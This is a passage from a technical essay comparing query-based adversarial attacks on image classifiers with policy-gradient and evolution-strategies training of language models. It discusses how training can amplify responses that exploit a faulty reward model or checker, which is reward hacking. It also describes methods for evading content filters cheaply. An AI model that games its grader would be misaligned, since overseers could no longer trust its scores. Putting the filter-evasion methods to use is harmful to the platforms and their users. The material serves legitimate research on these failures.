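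Their own detector first collects similar images using fingerprints with secret randomness and then examines the order of the classifier's scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores in an attack depend on one another over time. The designers expect the scores of harmless camera frames to lack this pattern. In their own tests, the detector caught every attack sequence and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier system. An attacker who knows about the second stage could try to disguise the order as well.

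### When some queries cost more than others

A person trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter pays little for an upload that the filter accepts. An upload that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

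where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the classifier puts in the class the attacker wants to escape, and $c_0$ and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ are the base cost of a query and the extra cost of a flagged one. In their tests on ResNet-50, the filter would have flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries made by ordinary label-only attacks. RayS needed only 328 queries in the median case, but 244 of them were flagged.

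Bisection causes part of the problem, since about half of its queries land on the flagged side of the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues replace it with a solution to the egg-dropping puzzle, in which the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. With one egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can likewise start from an image that the filter accepts and move towards the original in small steps until the filter flags the image.

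Suppose the attacker divides the line between the two images into 10,000 steps. Bisection finds the boundary in about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. Moving one step at a time takes up to 10,000 queries, but only one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move 100 steps at a time until the first flag and then search the last 100 steps one at a time, which takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

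This approach reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The modified RayS attack needed relatively few extra unflagged queries, and against a commercial detector of sexual images it reached the same median distance with 79 flagged queries instead of 172. For HopSkipJump, saving a third to almost half of the flagged queries required 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones.

Unflagged queries also use up accounts when an attack makes enough of them. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) uses the rules of X as an example. X allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after roughly five to ten violations. The modified HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches either limit, the flagged queries use up about ten accounts and the unflagged ones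 about 400.

Salmani and colleagues choose each test point according to the relative cost of flagged and unflagged queries. If a flagged query costs $c$ times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker tests the point $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the unflagged end of the interval to the flagged end. This is ordinary bisection when $c = 1$, and the test point is a quarter of the way along when $c = 3$. At $c = 1{,}000$, bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as this search.

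Salmani and colleagues also reduce flagged queries when estimating a direction, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought difficult. HopSkipJump shifts an image on the boundary, so about half of the shifted copies get flagged. Salmani and colleagues first move the image a little way into the accepted region, where fewer copies get flagged, and give each flagged result more weight in the estimate. Across a range of assumptions about how much worse a flagged query is than an unflagged one, their attacks improved on earlier ones by up to 40%.

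In training, a failed attempt usually uses no extra resources and doesn't prevent further attempts. A low-scoring rollout takes about as much computation as a high-scoring one of the same length, and the algorithm needs low scores to compare with high ones. Bakos and colleagues' agent lost ten points for failing, which affected what it learned but did not limit how often it could fail. A policy can therefore produce thousands of responses that its grader rejects, while an attacker on X could lose an account after about twenty posts. The exceptions include robots that can damage themselves while learning and runs that developers stop when they catch the policy cheating.

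## Is policy-gradient training the same kind of search?

Policy-gradient training and the NES attack estimate a gradient in the same way. Both draw samples from a probability distribution, score each one, and shift the distribution towards the samples that scored well. The attack samples slightly altered copies of one image, while policy-gradient training samples whole responses to many prompts. This difference affects which errors each search is likely to find.

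### One identity, two distributions

Let $p_\theta(z)$ be the probability of drawing the sample $z$ when the distribution has parameters $\theta$, and let $F(z)$ be the sample's score. The aim is to raise the average score:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_z p_\theta(z)\,F(z)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how often each sample comes up but not what it scores, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_z F(z)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(z)$$

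This sum runs over every possible sample, which is far too many to compute. But the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(z)=p_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)$. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[F(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

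A computer can therefore estimate the gradient by drawing a few samples, multiplying each score by the gradient of that sample's log-probability, and averaging. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, call the substitution a "trivial equality from calculus". This method doesn't require differentiating $F$, so an NES attacker needs only queries, and the score can also come from software tests or a person.

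Suppose a policy has one weight and gives response A with probability 0.25 and response B otherwise. The weight is the log-odds of A, so the gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for A and −0.25 for B. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, a quarter of the samples give a gradient estimate of 0.75 and the rest give 0. The average is 0.1875, which equals the rate at which the probability of A rises with the weight (0.25 × 0.75).

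To derive the NES attack, let $z=x+\sigma u$, where $x$ is the current image and $u$ is a random direction drawn from a standard normal distribution. The log-density of $z$ is $-\lVert z-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $u/\sigma$, which is the factor that multiplies each score in the attacker's gradient estimate.

To get REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, let $z$ be a response $y$ to a prompt $q$. A language model builds a response one token at a time, so the probability of the response is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

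$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $R(y)$ is the reward for the whole response.

*Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) points out that NES works with any distribution whose log-density has a computable gradient, not only a normal distribution. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018), NES closely follows a section of Williams's paper. The image attack, which uses NES, therefore derives from the reinforcement-learning algorithm it resembles.

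### How the two searches differ

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and used it to train a language model on mathematics problems. The table compares that training run with the targeted NES attack on ImageNet.

| | NES attack | DeepSeekMath training |
|---|---|---|
| What an update changes | The colour values of one image | The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model |
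| Where samples come from | Random noise around the current image | The model itself, already trained to solve such problems |
| What each score measures | The probability of the chosen label | A reward model's rating of a whole answer |
| Scores per update | 50, all for the same image | 64 for each question in the batch |
| What the search covers | One image | About 144,000 questions |

Both searches use the exact gradient of the log-probability of each sample they draw, but the attacker's gradient is just the random direction they drew. The policy's gradient comes from backpropagation through the language model and measures how each weight affects the probability of a response. Different responses depend on the same weights, so making one more probable usually makes similar responses more probable too, including responses to other prompts, whereas changing one photograph has no effect on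 any other.

The policy also starts with much better proposals. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. A pretrained model mostly produces fluent, relevant answers that differ in ways that might affect the reward, such as method, length or tone. For the same reason, the policy rarely produces the bizarre text on which a reward model may make its worst errors.

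An attacker can have a pretrained source of proposals as well. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) uses a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into realistic pictures and also works in reverse. The attacker converts a photograph into its noise code, uses NES to find a small shift of the code that fools the classifier, and converts the result back into a picture. A perturbation budget still limits the change. The altered pictures follow the structure of the original, which makes them harder to detect. Against defended classifiers, the attack succeeded more often and with fewer queries than a similar attack that adds plain noise. A search that favors realistic samples can therefore still find errors, although the preference probably affects which ones.

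A policy can also pool feedback from many prompts. Suppose that ending with a confident summary raises the reward by 0.1 on average, while other differences between responses give rewards a standard deviation of 1. With eight responses to one prompt, four of them with the summary, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7, which is too large to detect the effect. In a batch of 512 responses, the size Zhang and colleagues used, the standard error is about 0.09 if half the responses have the summary. One batch then gives a hint of the effect, and a few more make it clear.

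The attacker's main advantage is that it can direct many queries at a single input. Ilyas and colleagues used an average of 24,780 queries per ImageNet image. A training run with 64 responses per question would have to return to the same question about 387 times to collect as many scores for it. The attacker can also compare images that differ by a tiny, known amount, while two rollouts usually differ in many places.

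The attacker's result also has to work on only one input, so the search takes far fewer queries. In a separate test, Ilyas and colleagues looked for images that would keep the chosen wrong label after a rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, which meant raising the average score over many rotated copies. This took an average of 3.78 million queries per image, about 150 times as many as before, even with twice the perturbation budget. The test covered only ten images, so the ratio is rough. A policy's weights have to work across thousands of different prompts, and exploiting a grader's error on only one of them adds little to the average reward. Training should therefore favour errors that recur across prompts, such as a grader's preference for long answers, over the input-specific patterns that image attackers find.

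### Where the noise comes from

In REINFORCE, the reward multiplies the gradient of every token in the response. Suppose a 500-token solution fails because of an arithmetic error in one token. The update makes all 500 tokens less probable, including the correct steps before the error. Over many rollouts, the correct steps also appear in successful solutions, so their increases and decreases tend to cancel. In a single rollout, however, if the token gradients are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, the other 499 add up to a vector about √499 ≈ 22 times as large as the gradient of the wrong token.

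Scoring the steps separately reduces this problem. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores the end of each reasoning step. Each token receives the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and the later ones, so a step's score no longer affects the tokens after that step. The reward model must be able to judge unfinished solutions, and the policy has more scores to exploit.

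The original GRPO objective also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that this dilutes the penalty for rambling wrong answers, and recommends the Dr. GRPO variant, which corrects the length rule. Answers can therefore grow longer in training even if the grader gives no credit for length, so longer answers alone don't show that the policy is exploiting the grader.

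Small samples also add noise. If a policy solves a problem half the time, about 29% of groups of eight attempts contain at most two or at least six correct answers, so the same policy can look good or bad on the same prompt. Rare successes make this worse because the group comparison gives no update when every attempt fails. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how often this happens with real problems, using 64 attempts by the language model Llama-3.1-8B at each of 215,608 mathematics problems. At the model's success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but the model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and larger groups would not help with those. DAPO, another variant of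 GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, which avoids wasted updates but requires extra rollouts.

### Baselines and the group-relative advantage

Training algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting from the reward a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response. In the example with one weight, suppose the grader adds 10 points to everything, so that A earns 11 and B earns 10. The estimates become 8.25 for A and −2.5 for B. Their average is still 0.1875, but three quarters of the samples now push the weight the wrong way. Subtracting the mean reward of 10.25 changes the estimates to 0.5625 and 0.0625, which keeps the average the same and makes every sample push the weight the right way.

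A baseline $b$ leaves the average alone because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_z p_\theta(z)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. As Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, explain, PPO gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this network is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO replaces it with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt:

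$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage $\hat A_i$. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because a response's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

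Suppose a reward model gives eight responses the scores 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 15, and the last score is inflated because the response exploits an error in the reward model. The mean is 40/8 = 5. The squared differences from the mean are 9, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 100. Their average is 120/8 = 15, so the standard deviation is about 3.87.

| Score | Responses | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
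| 2 | 1 | −3 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −0.52 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | +10 | +2.58 |

The eighth response's inflated score raises the group mean to 5, which is also the score of the best honest response. That response therefore has an advantage of zero, and the update does not reinforce it. If the eighth response had scored 3, the mean would have been 3.5, and the best honest response would have had the group's highest advantage, 1.73.

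Dividing by the standard deviation also limits how much an extremely high score can affect the update. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. Raising the inflated score from 15 to 15,000 would hardly change the update, so GRPO gives the policy little extra push towards the very highest scores an attacker could find.

With pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the update for one prompt reduces to

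$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $k$ is the number of responses that pass, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the passing and failing responses. The update moves the policy away from the failures and towards the successes. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division in GRPO, it would be the square of that number.

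| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Factor with division | Factor without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

*What Broke & Why* criticises dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards because it gives the most weight to prompts whose responses nearly all pass or nearly all fail. This is true of single responses. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success in an even split gets 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that without the division, the lone success's advantage would be smaller by nearly a factor of three. But the update for the whole group is still largest when the group splits evenly, provided that passing and failing responses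 differ about as much in each case. A 7–1 split produces an update 66% as large as an even split's with the division, and 44% as large without it.

A new exploit also first appears as a lone success. When one response in eight gets past a faulty checker, GRPO reinforces it more than two and a half times as strongly as a success in an evenly split group. In a simulated run with 6,000 very simple prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Part of that gap may come from GRPO's larger steps, because the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

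Bay and Yearick show that including the response under evaluation in the group average only shrinks the advantage by a constant factor, even though a baseline must not depend on the response. The factor is 7/8 for a group of eight, compared with using the average of the other responses. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that discarding unanimous groups does cause a bias. If a policy succeeds 1% of the time, nearly every mixed group of eight has exactly one success, which makes the group average 0.125. Before the division, the success then gets an advantage of 0.875, when its true advantage over the policy's average is 0.99. The advantage is still positive, so the bias slightly slows the reinforcement of a rare success but doesn't prevent it.

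### Does reward only weight the updates?

Some writers on AI safety object to describing policy-gradient training as a search for high reward. They point out that the reward only sets the size and sign of each update, much like a learning rate that varies between responses. The policy produces its response before any reward is computed, and nobody gives it the goal of maximizing reward.

This is correct as a description of the update. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO as one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability. The coefficient is always 1 for fine-tuning on human-selected examples, and depends mainly on the advantage for GRPO. Davis and Recht likewise describe most reinforcement learning for language models as supervised learning on the model's own outputs. Nothing in the formula requires the policy to predict, represent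 or want the reward. The update rule doesn't settle whether a trained model ends up pursuing reward, which depends on what the model has learned.

But the same description fits the NES attack. The classifier's score only weights random directions, and the image contains no representation of the score. The attack still finds images that the classifier scores highly, because it repeatedly samples directions, scores the results and updates the image. A search can therefore find high-scoring inputs without a component that aims at the score.

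A simplified update shows why the average reward rises. Suppose training changes the probability of each response directly, in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average $\bar R$:

$$p'(y)=p(y)\big[1+\eta\,(R(y)-\bar R)\big]$$

Multiplying by $R(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the new average:

$$\bar R'=\bar R+\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

In policy-gradient training, the reward only weights the update, but the average reward still rises whenever the rewards differ. Suppose a policy gives good answers 90% of the time, poor answers 9% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0 and 3, so the average reward is 0.93. With a step size of $\eta=0.1$, one update makes the exploit about 21% more common and good answers only 0.7% more common. After 25 updates, the exploit makes up 54% of responses.

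Real updates change shared weights, so they follow this formula only loosely. A small enough step along the true gradient still raises the average reward, by about the step size times the squared length of the gradient. A large step or an unlucky sample can lower the average reward. The KL penalty and the cap on changes in token probabilities also limit how far the policy moves, sometimes even toward a high-scoring response that it has already sampled.

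The calculation also assumes that every response is weighted by its exact probability. With groups of eight sampled responses, an exploit with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups. An exploit with a probability of one in a million appears in about one group in 125,000, and its high reward has no effect until it is sampled.

Sampling from the updated policy partly overcomes this limit. Each policy-gradient update changes which responses the policy samples next, so a response that was once very rare can become common enough to receive a score. Training that only reweighted a fixed set of responses could never favour one outside the set. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One used answers from the original model, and the other used fresh answers from the model as it changed. The two methods performed about equally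 well early in training, but fresh answers gave clearly better results later. The experiment measured skill at mathematics, but the same process can lead a policy towards responses that its grader scores wrongly.

Davis and Recht prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, several common algorithms follow the gradient of an increasing function of the probability that a response passes. For REINFORCE the function is the probability $p$ itself, for a method that trains only on passing responses it is close to $\log p$, and for GRPO it is close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The choice of function affects the relative weight training gives to easy and hard prompts, but all three functions are highest when every response passes. The proof uses only the checker's verdicts, so it also applies when the checker accepts a wrong answer.

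*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) uses "optimise" for a process that produces a series of policies and tends to move towards those with higher reward. Such a process may never reach the best policy, and none of its policies has to contain a goal. It can still exploit a faulty grader if its samples include responses that the grader scores too highly.

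## Why can a weak signal steer so many pixels or weights?

A search guided by a few numbers can adjust hundreds of thousands of pixels because only a small part of each step has to point the right way. An image attacker's perturbation budget is usually many times larger than the smallest change that would fool the classifier, so most of the perturbation can be useless. Training has no such budget, but most random changes to a pretrained language model's weights seem to do little harm, so a search through billions of weights can also take mostly useless steps. The worst-case theory of zeroth-order optimization assumes neither advantage and predicts much slower progress.

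### The worst case

Duchi and colleagues prove that, for convex functions, after $k$ rounds of two evaluations each, the average gap between the value reached and the lowest possible value is at most about

$$2RG\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

Here $R$ bounds the distance to the lowest point, $G$ bounds the function's steepness, and $d$ is the number of values to adjust. The corresponding bound for exact gradients doesn't contain $d$. Nesterov's earlier analysis, later published with Spokoiny (2017), gave a bound worse by another factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

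Duchi and colleagues' bound implies that a task that takes ten gradient steps could take 1.5 million rounds on a 224-by-224 image and 70 billion on a model with seven billion weights. Yet the median targeted NES attack used 11,550 queries on images with 268,203 colour values, or one query for every 23 values. These results are consistent because the bound covers the hardest function in a broad class, and a classifier's score near a photograph is much easier to optimise.

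### How accurate a step has to be

Suppose an attacker measures the exact slope along each of $n$ random directions $u_i$, with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. If $g$ is the true gradient, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

On average, the part of this estimate that lies along $g$ is exactly as long as $g$. The whole estimate is much longer, because each random direction also adds movement at right angles to $g$. Its average squared length is $(n+d+1)/n$ times that of $g$, so the cosine similarity with the true gradient is about

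$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}$$

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. With 100 opposite pairs of queries, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true gradient is 0.026, so a step of length 1 along the estimate moves only 0.026 along the true gradient.

Whether that is enough depends on the perturbation budget. For a linear classifier, with distances measured by the Euclidean norm, the shortest change that flips the label points along the gradient. If the budget is ten times the length of that change, a step that uses the whole budget flips the label whenever its cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1. The table applies the same rule to other budgets.

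| Budget, as a multiple of the shortest adversarial change | Cosine needed | Pairs of queries | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50,200 | 100,400 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 6,270 | 12,540 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,520 | 3,040 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 377 | 754 |

Doubling the budget cuts the number of queries to roughly a quarter. For comparison, measuring the slope along every colour value with two-sided differences would take 301,056 queries.

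Real budgets are large by this standard. A max-norm budget of 0.05 allows a 224-by-224 image to change by a Euclidean distance of up to 19.4, while untargeted HopSkipJump attacks on ImageNet found adversarial images at a median distance of 0.84. The budget is about 23 times that median, so the linear rule gives about 280 pairs, or 560 queries. NES took 1,335 queries on average in Wang's tests, which is reasonably close to the estimate given that the calculation treats the network as linear and mixes two norms.

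As in NES, the attacker can spread the pairs over many small steps. In a linear model, 61 steps that each use 25 pairs add up to the same movement as one large step that uses all 1,525 pairs, as long as the attacker doesn't rescale each step individually.

*Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used 40 random directions per step to attack Inception-v3. The attack succeeded on 97% of images with an average of 582 queries, or about 14 steps. In a linear model, the directions from all 14 steps would give a combined cosine of about 0.05 with the gradient. But the attack could change every colour value by up to 0.2, which allows a Euclidean distance of about 104, or roughly 60% of the typical distance between two photographs of that size. The method also rescales each step using an estimate of how sensitive the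 class probability is to each change, so the linear calculation only partly explains the result.

### Random changes to every weight

By the same calculation, this method looks hopeless for the weights of a language model. With seven billion weights and 30 random directions, the cosine is about 0.000065, and reaching 0.1 would take about 71 million directions. Ordinary policy-gradient training avoids this problem because backpropagation gives the exact gradient of each rollout's log-probability. Training by random changes to the weights is harder and more closely resembles a query attack.

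In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) nevertheless fine-tuned models with up to 66 billion weights this way. Their method, MeZO, applies the opposite-pair estimate from NES to the weights instead of the pixels, and measures the loss on a batch of examples. Each step uses one random direction and two runs of the model, with no backpropagation.

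On OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, the best of three versions of MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. On one of the others, it fell short by 14 points. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison was less favorable on a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, with 16 training examples per class. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports that MeZO averaged 64.8 across six tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged 73.0.

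Malladi and colleagues explain why MeZO works by starting from two effects of a step. The part of the step that follows the gradient downhill lowers the loss in proportion to that part's length. Curvature raises the loss in proportion to the square of the whole step's length, including the part that doesn't follow the gradient. A gradient estimate from one random direction has about $d$ times the squared length of the true gradient. If the loss curved equally sharply in every direction, the learner would have to make each step $d$ times smaller, and training would take about $d$ times as long.

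The loss of a trained network probably doesn't curve that way. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. Its effective rank is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{\lVert H\rVert}$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvatures along a full set of perpendicular directions and $\lVert H\rVert$ is the largest of them. If 100 directions curve equally sharply and all the others are flat, the effective rank is 100, even in a model with 13 billion weights. Nearly all the useless movement then goes in flat directions, where it does no damage. Malladi and colleagues prove that the slowdown depends on $r$ instead of $d$ when the effective rank is low around the current weights.

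The MeZO paper assumes that the loss curvature has low rank, because measuring the rank in a large language model would take too much computation. It cites earlier findings that most curvatures in trained networks are close to zero and that fine-tuning can succeed while adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. MeZO ran for 32 times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning, which fits the theory, but the experimenters chose both step counts in advance, so the ratio doesn't measure the slowdown.

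MeZO also worked only when each example included a prompt that made the task resemble the text prediction the model had learned in pretraining. The proof similarly assumes that the model has already trained for many steps on the task's objective.

Most of these experiments used the cross-entropy loss, which changes smoothly with the probability of the correct answer. Training RoBERTa-large on accuracy, a coarser signal, lowered its score from 93.3 to 92.7 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but from 94.3 to 68.6 on sorting questions by type.

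### Thirty altered copies

Evolution strategies use several random directions per step. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 randomly altered copies of a language model and scored each copy's answers. They then averaged the 30 random changes, weighting each by how far its copy scored above or below the average, and moved the original model's weights by the result. Earlier experiments had used 10,000 or more copies of far smaller models, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) says people had long assumed that the method needs thousands of copies.

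Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. All the training methods used the same number of puzzle evaluations. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
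| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The comparison covers one task and comes from people promoting the method, although they tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model and used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run. The result is still strong evidence that thirty scores per step can train billions of weights.

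Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, report in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for most of the training in these runs, all 30 altered copies scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Suppose the original solves 700 of 800 puzzles and three altered copies solve 610, 600 and 590. All three random changes lowered the score, but the first lowered it less than the third, so the update moves towards the first and away from the third.

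The update also does less damage than each of the 30 random changes it averages, because most of their useless movement cancels out. With the settings in that experiment, the update is only about an eleventh as long as each random change. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the length, so it falls by a factor of about 120. The model still works even though its weights move about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement.

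Dailey and colleagues also tried much smaller random changes. More of the altered copies then beat the original, but training made less progress. Tiny changes to the weights make the number of solved puzzles vary unpredictably, and this variation hid the useful differences. Basing each step on more than about 30 copies brought little further improvement. They argue that averaging has removed most of the damage from curvature by that point.

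*Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same tiny useful component and concludes that direct evolution strategies are "ineffective and unstable" for large language models. It recommends confining the search to a small space that contains directions relevant to the task. The size of the useful component doesn't settle this disagreement, because the effect of the useless movement depends on the curvature. Both late decline and continued improvement appear in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with half a billion weights got worse late in training with populations of 8 and 16 but kept improving with 32 and 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, populations from 16 to 64 gave similar results.

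Some failures with small populations have a simpler cause. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used two opposite pairs per step and marked each answer right or wrong. A pair gives no information when both altered models solve the same number of problems. They approximate the probability of such a tie as

$$q\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}}$$

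where $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, $p$ is the model's accuracy, and $\rho$ measures how often the two altered models succeed on the same problems. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and batches of 16 problems, 19% of pairs tied, so both pairs would tie in only about 4% of steps.

Training still collapsed, because dividing by the standard deviation of two numbers discards the size of the difference between them, so a gap of one problem produced as large an update as a gap of ten. Without the division, the same model rose to about 55% on GSM8K. The half-billion-weight model, which began at about 31%, avoided collapse but did not improve. Cho and Han attribute this to its limited ability at the task.

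Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers, scoring each answer's length against that of the shortest correct one. GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without a KL penalty and did not produce such strings. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour solutions that still score well after random changes to the weights, so an exploit that needs precise weights gains little. If so, a search can train a model well and still be poor at finding delicate errors. The researchers ran each setting only four times on one reward and did not test the explanation directly.

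### How many bits a reward carries

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout. It carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If a rollout passes with probability $p$, the average information in its reward is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A success-or-failure result carries an average of about 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and 0.00002 bits at one in a million. A reward model's decimal score can carry more, though some of its digits may be noise.

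Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that the small amount of information in a reward should fit into a very small update. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a written solution, and because nothing marks which features matter, it has to absorb the author's wording along with the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts also contain plenty of irrelevant detail, but only features that affect success are consistently associated with higher reward, so the effects of the others tend to cancel over many rollouts.

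The experiment used an adapter, a small set of trainable numbers that modifies a frozen model. Each number controls a fixed random pattern of changes along the directions in which each weight matrix has its strongest effect. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so changing one number can alter the whole model. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with GRPO, making three passes through 7,500 problems and sampling four answers per problem in each pass. The 90,000 rewards carry at most 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the adapter can hold. The table gives the reported accuracy.

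| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In separate results from training on harder problems, the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the model with 13 trained numbers at 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points instead of 15. The harder tests in that set give clearer evidence. Across six benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 with all 7.6 billion weights trained, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

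The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also confounded, because the supervised model learned from solutions in the dataset while the reinforcement-learning model learned from its own attempts. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers might need a smaller update, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results could then differ.

The researchers think the update can be small because the model already has the knowledge and mainly has to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Differences between models support this. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. All the tests were in mathematics.

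### Selecting a behaviour and specifying one

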